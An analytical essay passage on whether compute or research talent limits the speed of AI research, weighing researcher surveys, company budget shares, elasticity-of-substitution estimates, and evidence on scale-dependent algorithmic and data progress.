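A larger survey suggests that talent is scarcer than compute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their use of compute. More of them named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects. The survey team told AIhub, a website about AI research, that most respondents would spend extra funding on talent first. Researchers more often had to change their plans because they lacked talent or data than because they lacked compute.

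This is only weak evidence about the leading AI companies. Part of the industry sample was mostly people at start-ups, and the survey came out in 2023, when AI companies spent less on compute than they do now. Researchers could also rank talent first and still benefit greatly from more compute. If labour has an exponent of 0.67 and compute 0.33, talent matters twice as much as compute, but ten times the compute still roughly doubles the speed of research.

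People closer to the leading companies also put a high value on skill. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.43, a company would need about 70 times the compute to get the same speedup.

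The respondents attributed a factor of about 3.25 to choosing better experiments. This skill partly replaces compute, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. This is evidence that the elasticity of substitution is not very low, although the respondents were friends of two forecasters and were answering about a hypothetical company.

The same forecasters' original model of when AI would automate coding counted only labour as an input to software progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) added experiment compute, which made the predicted date about a year later. Other corrections delayed it by about four more years.

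### Companies that ran short

A company that is actually short of compute would be better evidence than an imagined one, and Chinese developers are the obvious candidates because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. The best known is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slower connections, and V3 performed close to the best American models of the time. Labour did replace some of the missing compute here, at least for the final training run.

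It is hard to estimate an exponent from DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek could build on methods that other companies had published or demonstrated, and its parent, a hedge fund, had bought thousands of advanced chips before the export controls took effect. The training cost DeepSeek published excludes its earlier research and experiments, which used the compute that matters here. Nobody knows how fast the same engineers would have progressed with ten times the chips.

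In Denain and Wu's spending figures, final training runs took a larger share of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI. This may be because companies with less compute cut back on experiments first. But companies that follow a leader also need fewer experiments, because they already know which approaches worked.

A sudden gain in compute would more closely test whether ten times more compute makes progress ten times faster, but companies usually arrange large chip purchases well in advance, so a clear example is unlikely.

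### How reliable are the answers?

Researchers at the leading companies have probably never seen compute multiply while the staff stayed the same, so they have to guess what the effect would be. Their guesses may be inaccurate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI tools were speeding up their work, even though they had used the tools. Estimates of the effect of a hypothetical increase in compute are unlikely to be more accurate.

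Some of the asymmetry in the Slack poll may come from the wording of its questions. The same essay describes a 2023 survey on when AI would reach certain milestones, in which researchers' answers changed greatly depending on whether they gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. Questions about ten times the compute and a tenth of it could produce a similar discrepancy.

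Respondents may also confuse their own team's shortage with the field's. Someone whose jobs wait in a queue may work on a team that gets few of the company's chips. More compute for that team alone would let it run experiments that nobody else is running, but if every team got more, some of their experiments would duplicate each other. But a person who thinks only about their own work leaves out the discoveries that colleagues would make with their extra compute. The Slack and Twitter polls were about individual progress, so their estimates could be too high or too low for a whole company.

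Extra compute may also speed up a research team more today than these answers suggest, because AI agents now do much more of the coding than they did when researchers answered the polls and interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a company that gives its most important team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them. They guessed that the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because chips would sit idle or do unimportant work while people wrote code. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.25, or 1.8 times the speed with ten times the compute. They thought the team might work about five times as fast for a while, an exponent close to 1, if AI systems wrote the code far faster than people can.

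## What do the labs' records of staff and compute show?

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on chips and how much on staff. If they choose sensibly, we can infer from their spending what each input is worth to them. How the mix changes as prices change gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, which determines how quickly the returns to extra compute fall. The share of the budget spent on compute at a given time gives the compute exponent at that time.

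### How purchases reveal the elasticity

Suppose the price of compute halves and researchers' pay stays the same. With a σ of 1, a company that minimises its costs buys twice as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of its budget stays the same. With a σ of 2, it buys four times as much, so compute's share rises. With a σ near zero, each researcher can use only a roughly fixed amount of compute, so the company buys about the same amount per researcher and compute's share falls.

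With the CES formula, the cheapest mix of compute and staff satisfies

ln(C / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + a constant,

where C is experiment compute, L is the number of staff, w is pay per person and r is the price of a unit of compute. If one plots compute per employee against pay relative to the price of compute, both as logarithms, the slope is σ.

The main advantage of this calculation is that it needs no measure of research progress. It also doesn't need to account for the parallelisation penalty or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, because these affect what a given research effort achieves, not the cheapest mix of staff and compute to supply it. But the slope equals σ only if companies minimise their costs at these prices and nothing else altered the mix over the same years.

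### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu applied this method to OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They count each company in each year as one observation and report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25. They stop at 2024 because they assume that AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

Few of the numbers come from the companies' own accounts. The headcounts are estimates from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who work on operations and products. Including them doesn't distort the results if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu took pay from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, news reports and websites where employees report their salaries. They calculated the price of compute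 by dividing the cloud rental rate of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips can perform.

The weakest number is experiment compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a year, using Epoch AI's database, and assumed that experiment compute was one third of the total. They applied this ratio, which comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, to every company in every year.

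They then estimated σ in two ways. The compute version measures experiment compute in operations, as in the formula above. The frontier version divides a company's experiment compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier-size experiments it can run. Both versions compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

| Data | σ, compute version | σ, frontier version |
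|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

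The first number in brackets is the usual standard error. The second comes from a simulation that adds random noise to the data, to reflect how inaccurate Whitfill and Wu think their figures are. The simulated errors are more reliable because the usual method works poorly with only four companies.

In the compute version, compute and labour are strong substitutes, with a σ of 2.58. If the two inputs have equal weights, ten times the compute makes research 4.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices the other way lowers σ to 0.89 and the speedup to 2.9 times. A σ below 1 would make the two inputs complements, though this estimate is only about one standard error below 1.

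The frontier version estimates σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, so Whitfill and Wu treat this as zero within the margin of error, which means that neither input can replace the other. If a company already had both in the right proportion, increasing either experiment compute or the number of researchers tenfold alone would not speed up its research. A σ near zero is therefore not evidence that compute in particular is scarce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the factory figure of 0.7, for which ten times the compute gives 2.4 times the speed, since two simulated standard errors above the estimate is 0.74.

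### The assumption that reverses the answer

The two versions use the same data. They differ only in whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the price of compute halves over a few years while pay and staff numbers stay the same. A company makes its training runs ten times larger and buys ten times as much compute for experiments. In the compute version, pay has doubled relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher has risen tenfold, so σ is 3.3 (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 2). In the frontier version, each experiment takes ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

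Similarly, compute at the four companies became much cheaper relative to staff pay, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay did.

Whitfill and Wu think the compute version has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. This first led them to lean towards the frontier version, though they admitted that the argument was far from conclusive. If both versions leave out something important, the extra variable could make the estimate worse.

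Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Some methods help only at large scale, which favours the frontier version. The frontier version still allows experiments to be smaller than the final run. If runs a thousandth of the size are informative, a company can do a thousand times as many of them, and the estimate of σ doesn't change. The estimate would be wrong, though, if researchers became better at learning from small runs during those ten years, because the compute needed for an informative experiment would then have risen less than it does in the frontier version.

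A more basic problem is that the data contain no independent measure of experiment compute. It is always one third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes and only headcount can respond to prices. The frontier version in effect tests whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute. The estimate near zero means that they did not. People and experiments may be complements, but companies that were hiring as fast as they could would show the same pattern. Whitfill and Wu warn that the fixed ratio could make this estimate "badly wrong".

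The fixed ratio also affects the compute version, because the slope then shows how training compute per employee grew as compute became cheaper. Companies also trained larger models because these had proved better and investors would pay for them. The regression counts that growth as an effect of prices, so its estimate of σ is probably too high.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the result to support one of its two answers, that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They say that the data are poor and that it is unclear whether companies need more experiment compute when their training runs grow.

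### Objections to the estimates

Readers of an early version raised further objections online. One reader compared the compute figures with OpenAI's spending. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 came to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

Whitfill replied that an undercount leaves the slope unchanged as long as it is unrelated to relative prices, though he agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the estimates. He is right, but the condition is doubtful, because compute became cheaper over the period and an undercount that grew over time would therefore be related to prices. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If so, the rest was about nine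 times as large as the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third as large. If companies used a smaller share of their compute for experiments in 2016 than in 2024, experiment compute has grown faster than the data show, and the compute version should have given an even higher σ.

Another objection, which Davidson also makes, is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill accepts that the compute version would then be wrong, because it understates how quickly compute became cheaper. Better software multiplies effective compute and the number of experiments per dollar by the same factor, so including it would pull the estimate down towards 1. In the frontier version, the software gains cancel out because they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient to the same degree. Whitfill notes that the gains would not cancel out if a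 company stopped training larger models for a while, because its experiments would then become cheaper as its software improved.

A third reader doubted that companies minimise their costs. This reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5 and that doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Those guesses correspond to exponents of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of about 2.5. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, a company that minimised its costs would also spend about 2.5 times as much on wages as on research compute. The reader thought Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of that.

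Whitfill answered that the best available figure for the spending ratio was 0.7, from OpenAI, which reduces the mismatch to a factor of about 3.5. He still accepted the general point. Companies that hire very quickly have extra costs, such as training new staff, and those that buy many chips may get discounts. If these costs or discounts changed over time, they would bias σ. He suggested that adding the previous year's staff numbers to the regression might correct part of the bias. The reader's guesses are no more reliable than the polls of researchers, but with an exponent of 0.24, ten times the compute gives only 1.7 times the speed.

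Whitfill also agreed that σ may not have stayed constant. The data give some support to this, since the compute version's estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020. With only 16 observations left, the difference could easily be chance. But today's leading companies are much more like those of 2024 than the DeepMind of 2014, so the later years are more relevant to what ten times the compute would do now.

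### What the research budget implies

If a company minimises its costs, compute's share of its research budget equals the compute exponent, and finding that share doesn't require a history of prices. According to press figures that Whitfill considers the best available, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. In millions of dollars, the exponent is therefore

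1,000 / (1,000 + 700) = 0.59.

With a Cobb-Douglas formula, ten times the compute would then make research 10^0.59, or about 3.9, times as fast.

The budget share gives the exponent at the current level of compute for other values of σ too, so the Cobb-Douglas formula matters only for extrapolating to ten times the compute. Starting from an exponent of 0.59, ten times the compute gives a speedup of 3.0 if ρ is −0.4, the factory value, and 5.5 if σ is 2.58, the value from the compute version.

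How the spending is counted matters at least as much. Epoch AI doubles the $1 billion figure to $2 billion because OpenAI spread the cost over several years. It is also unclear how OpenAI distinguishes research compute from training compute. If everything except the final training runs counts as research, the figure rises to about $4.5 billion.

The staff figure overstates research pay by including people who don't do research, but it also leaves out shares, which make up much of the pay at these companies. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40 per cent of total pay, which would raise the figure from $700 million to $1.75 billion.

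| Compute counted | Staff cost counted | Exponent | Speed with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | $1.75 billion, total pay | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| $1 billion, as reported | $0.7 billion, salaries | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| $2 billion, spending in 2024 | $0.7 billion, salaries | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| $4.5 billion, all except final runs | $1.75 billion, total pay | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| $4.5 billion, all except final runs | $0.7 billion, salaries | 0.87 | 7.3 |

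Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill made similar corrections. They started with the same 59 per cent, then counted only research staff, included stock pay and used a broader definition of research spending. Together, these changes raised compute's share to about 75 per cent. They settled on the average of the two figures, 0.67, which means ten times the compute makes progress 4.7 times as fast.

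They needed the exponent to work out how research effort at OpenAI had grown. They estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With exponents of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew threefold. The logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort is about 0.95. This matches the value of λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast of METR's time horizon, but the appendix to that forecast reverses the exponents, with 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute. The spending figures support the larger exponent on compute. With that exponent, the lasting gain in software efficiency from running ten times as many experiments would be about 4.3-fold instead of 2.1-fold.

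### Newer figures

Figures for compute after 2024 are easier to find than figures for pay. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes the compute used to serve customers, and we can't calculate a new exponent from it without OpenAI's staff costs.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how its spending divides between compute and staff. Tom's Hardware puts its compute for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over twelve months and revenue as $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests a little over 5,000 employees. If each cost $1 million a year, half a year's pay would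 be about $2.6 billion. Compute would then be 70 per cent of combined spending on compute and pay, and ten times the compute would give about 5 times the speed. If each cost $2 million, compute's share would be 53 per cent, and ten times the compute would give about 3.4 times the speed.

Even with exact pay figures, this estimate would not isolate experiment compute, because the $5.93 billion also includes final training runs and the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's staff. Where Claude does researchers' work, that cost should count as labour, and counting it that way would lower the exponent.

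Anthropic's growth also casts doubt on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which budget shares stay constant when prices change. Its revenue grew about 13-fold in a year and its revenue per employee 4.7-fold, so its staff grew nearly threefold. Its spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew fivefold. Unless pay per employee rose by around 80 per cent, compute took a larger share of the budget than before. If σ is above 1, that share should rise as compute gets cheaper. But it would also rise if experiments had to become larger, and Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ because of the same ambiguity.

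### When the budget share misleads

The budget share equals the exponent only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, and the leading AI companies often can't. Anthropic links its recent revenue growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, so its spending in a given month partly reflects what it expected more than a year earlier. It can also use its chips to serve customers, who want more capacity than it can supply. Using a chip for research therefore means giving up revenue that may be well above what Anthropic paid for the chip.

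If the true cost of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 had been twice its price, the exponent would have been 0.74 instead of 0.59, and ten times the compute would have made progress 5.5 times as fast. A shortage of good researchers lowers the exponent. If OpenAI could not hire as many as it wanted, and the last dollar spent on staff was worth twice as much as the last dollar spent on compute, the exponent would have been 0.42, and ten times the compute would have made progress 2.6 times as fast.

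The method also assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the speed, which means the two exponents add up to 1. Budgets can't be used to check this, because they show only the ratio of the exponents. If the exponents add up to 0.8 because of the parallelisation penalty, OpenAI's compute exponent falls from 0.59 to 0.47, and ten times the compute gives 3.0 times the speed.

### An earlier estimate from computer vision

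An older study avoided these assumptions about spending by measuring research output directly. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 AI models that sorted images into categories or located objects in them, from papers published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's accuracy with that of the earlier models it built on, and estimated how much the improvement depended on compute and on the research team's skill.

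Skill is hard to measure, so the study trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the quality of its journal or conference from its authors' records. The network had to compress everything it used about the authors into a single number, which the study used as its measure of skill.

One per cent more compute was associated with 0.11 to 0.14 per cent more progress in classifying images and about 0.25 per cent more in locating objects. With both tasks combined, the exponent on compute was 0.145 to 0.176, so ten times the compute gives only 1.4 to 1.5 times the speed of progress. The exponent on skill was nearly twice as large, at 0.28 to 0.30.

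These exponents add up to less than 0.5, so they imply strongly diminishing returns even when both inputs grow. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, as the budget method assumes, the exponent on compute is 0.34 to 0.37, and ten times more compute makes progress 2.2 to 2.3 times faster. Across all the study's estimates, the best share of a company's research budget to spend on compute ranges from 29 to 44 per cent. OpenAI's 59 per cent in 2024 was well above this range, even on the lower count of its research compute.

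Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution and found values very close to 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. This supports the Cobb-Douglas formula for small computer vision projects, but the study used an approximation that works best when the elasticity is near 1.

The study is only indirect evidence of what more experiments would do. Its compute figure covers only the training of the published model, leaving out experiments that failed or never led to a paper, and a larger model can be more accurate without any new idea. The skill scores also have no natural unit, as stated in the study, so the exponent on skill depends on the scale used. Squaring every score would halve that exponent, and with it the apparent advantage of skill over compute.

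## Why does past progress not settle it?

AI has improved quickly over the past decade, and the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year. It is hard to tell how much the extra compute sped up research, because almost everything else that could have helped was growing too. In recent years the leading companies doubled or tripled their staff annually, raised more money and spent far more on training data. Surge AI, which sells such data, has passed $1 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

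When inputs grow together, very different theories can fit the same history. In the invented example below, a company's compute quadruples every year, its staff doubles and its research speed doubles. A Cobb-Douglas formula fits this history with exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.2 for staff, but also with 0.1 for compute and 0.8 for staff.

| | Compute | Staff | Speed, compute exponent 0.4 | Speed, compute exponent 0.1 |
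|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 3 with ten times the compute | 640 | 8 | 20 | 10 |

Both formulas fit the three years perfectly, because 4^0.4 × 2^0.2 and 4^0.1 × 2^0.8 both equal 2. They differ only in the last row, where compute grows and staff doesn't: the first predicts 2.5 times the speed and the second 1.3 times. Any other pair of exponents fits equally well if twice the compute exponent plus the staff exponent equals 1. The compute exponent could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5, and more years of the same growth wouldn't narrow the range.

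Real growth was less regular, so statistics can separate the inputs to some extent. But the figures contain large errors, and there are more than two inputs. Software efficiency also seems to have grown at a fairly steady rate while the inputs multiplied, presumably because ideas became harder to find. How much harder is also unknown. The estimates from company budgets avoid the problem only by assuming that companies spend their money sensibly. A cleaner test would be to change compute deliberately while keeping the staff the same.

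Comparing companies instead of years has a similar problem, since companies with more compute may also have better methods. In one of its main estimates of software progress, Epoch AI assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

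*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. All three cover a period when training runs were growing rapidly, so in each one, gains attributed to new methods could have come from larger runs.

### A method that helps more at larger scale

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should need about a million times less compute to reach the same ability. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

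A possible explanation is *scale-dependent innovation*, meaning methods whose benefit grows with training compute. The main example is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind today's language models, compares all the words with one another at once.

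Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the benefit of a new method changes with scale. They define the gain, f(C), so that a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with compute C / f(C). If f is the same at every scale, one small test is enough to measure the gain, but if f grows with C, a small test understates the gain in a large training run.

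The researchers began with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the newer components saved little compute. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and moving a normalisation step by 1.87. When the researchers reverted four components together, the combined gain was only 1.33-fold, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.43-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern model work best together, so a single old part harms performance more than a full set of old parts, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

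Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The modern transformer kept about the same lead over the older version at every size, but its lead over the LSTM grew quickly as the models got larger. They then extrapolated the trend to much larger training runs.

| Training compute (operations) | Efficiency gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 times | experiment |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 times | experiment |
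| 1.3 × 10^22 (2023 frontier) | 6,930 times | extrapolation |
| 2 × 10^23 (2025 frontier) | 21,400 times | extrapolation |

The extrapolated totals also include a twofold gain from *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues took the estimate of that gain from other studies. For comparison, a widely used estimate of software progress from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold.

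Two scale-dependent changes account for 91 per cent of the 2025 total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes almost another factor of ten. Under an influential rule from 2020, extra compute was to be used mostly for larger models, but later work found that the data should grow just as fast. Following the old rule wastes more and more compute at the largest scales.

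Measured software progress can therefore continue for years without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate. Their efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, ten times the training compute makes the same software look about 2.2 times as efficient relative to LSTMs.

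The extrapolation is a weak point. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the largest totals assume that the trend holds for about six more orders of magnitude, which it may not. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. A revised version of the paper lowers the 2023 total to about 3,360-fold, with a range from 485 to 35,860 depending on the assumptions. The widening lead in the experiments is better supported than any of these totals.

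The paper may also understate scale dependence because it treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates a twentyfold gain at only 10^20.

### New ideas without more compute

Forethought used the first version of these results to estimate how fast software would have improved if training runs had never grown. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with the usual estimate of 21,400-fold. That is about 7 doublings instead of 14, or one every 13 months instead of every 7.

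Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 2.6-fold gain to scale-independent changes. If the other methods together gave only that much, efficiency at a fixed scale would have taken almost six years to double once researchers had switched to transformers. These figures cover only how well models learn to predict text, so they leave out better data and most later training, which have contributed much of the recent progress.

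If researchers kept having ideas but compute stopped growing, the benefit of their existing methods would stop growing too, and they might miss new methods that work only at larger scale. This suggests that software would improve more slowly than in the past. Forethought thinks the evidence could also support a higher forecast, because different methods become available at different levels of compute, and today's level may offer many more good ones than past levels did. But this only makes the past a less reliable guide and gives no particular reason to expect faster progress.

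Scale-dependent innovation makes compute more valuable overall, but that does not mean more experiments speed up research. The measured gains came from larger training runs. An estimate that ignores this overstates the contribution of everything that goes into finding new methods, including experiment compute. The earlier estimate of a lasting 4.3-fold gain in software efficiency from ten times the experiments used a λ/β of 0.95 and a compute exponent of 0.67. If half of the measured progress came from larger training runs, λ/β would be about half as large and the lasting gain would be about 2.1-fold.

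Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise the same concern about estimates of the returns to research labour. They call these returns r, which is λ/β with labour as the only input that grows. If AI systems did all the research, progress would speed up on its own if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Published central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide margins of error. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates are biased upwards because they come from a period of rapid growth in compute. If growing compute accounted for half of the measured progress in those fields, the range would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below 1. Other flaws bias the estimates downwards, such as leaving out most improvements made after a model's initial training.

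Larger experiments may also make scale-dependent methods easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. With today's compute, a good transformer might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so nobody could miss its advantage. Ten times the compute could then replace some of the researchers' skill, which would raise the compute exponent.

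### Which innovations need a lot of compute?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides innovations into *compute-independent* ones, which help at every scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which help little or even do harm without enough compute. He classes the transformer as compute-dependent and estimates that such innovations account for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain.

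*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with and without several innovations. Three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse than the baseline and matched it only as the models grew.

The test therefore supports the half of the distinction that says compute-dependent methods don't help small models. Its models had only about 165 million parameters, so it never reached a scale at which those methods did help. The evidence for large gains comes from published results instead. Sanderson and colleagues took the transformer's gain from the original 2017 machine translation experiments, where it matched or beat earlier systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. They estimate a sevenfold gain for mixture of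 experts, while Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain.

The figure of 99 per cent also depends on how gains that multiply are divided up. The study's estimates for the transformer, sparse attention (which compares each word with only some of the others) and mixture of experts multiply to a gain of between 670-fold and 2,450-fold. Measured in logarithms, these three account for about 85 per cent of a total that also includes the 3.5-fold gain, close to the 91 per cent in Gundlach and colleagues' results.

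Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This goes further than the study by Sanderson and colleagues, who classify an innovation by where it gives its main benefit and accept that researchers often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments. The original transformer experiments, for example, used between 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 operations, at least ten thousand times less than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the frontier in 2025.

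Josephson acknowledges further limits. The study measured only how well models predict text, kept the data fixed and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. One of the three methods behind the 3.5-fold gain, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so whether it counts depends on what one means by compute.

### Better data

Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best argument that most of the gains came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web text but now use heavily filtered and often artificial data aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge grants that algorithms have recently begun to matter more, for example in reinforcement learning.

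Some of the apparent gain from better data comes from compute used on other models. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold in software efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The same omission can occur when a small model trains on artificial data produced by a larger one.

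*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, reports an experiment that separates the effect of data from that of algorithms. The experiment paired seven methods of building and training a model, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same years. At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest method reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

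The essay describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But its compute figures suggest considerable overlap. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined gain was measured at about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Both figures could differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The small runs also understate the value of model design, since much of that work prevents problems such as unstable training in very large runs. Without that work, companies could not have used all the compute they bought.

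Ho points out that recent progress fits the data explanation better than scale dependence, because models kept improving in a year when training compute barely grew. But improving the data also takes compute, because developers usually test a change to the data by training models with and without it. More experiment compute lets them test more changes. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could do much of this work.

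### What small experiments can predict

Small experiments often predict the results of large training runs well, which makes scale dependence less of an obstacle to research. Developers can train a series of small models, plot performance against compute and extend the line. Gundlach and colleagues used this method to find that the transformer improved faster with compute than the LSTM, and their models had at most 29 million parameters. The transformer was already six times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale, so a test at that scale alone would have picked the right design but greatly understated its advantage at larger scales.

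Tom Davidson observes that software progress did not slow down as large experiments became rarer, which also suggests that small ones are informative. Josephson replies that experiments now called "small" can use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is little compared with training GPT-4 but far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. He argues that companies need a lot of chips to run experiments large enough to reveal compute-dependent effects, even if they don't need to run full-scale experiments constantly.

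Researchers may also discover only later that an extrapolation was wrong. The 2020 rule for balancing model size and data was fitted to small training runs, and it was wrong partly because those runs were small. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Trusting such an innovation is the opposite error from overlooking a good method, and a company can catch it only with a larger test.

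For some methods, small models show no trend that researchers can extend to larger ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model does when it succeeds, so a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Small experiments are most useful when a change already has a measurable effect in small models, as a new architecture can have on text prediction.

Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and they note that further research could improve extrapolation. Better extrapolation would help companies choose the right methods with less experiment compute, but they would still need large training runs to get most of the benefit from scale-dependent methods.

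## How could one tell whether there is already enough compute?

AI research may be going at its present speed because chips are scarce, because researchers are scarce, or because companies have about the right amount of both. Measuring the speed more accurately would not show which explanation is right, because all three fit the same speed. Economists call this an *identification problem*, and only a change in the number of chips or researchers can separate the explanations.

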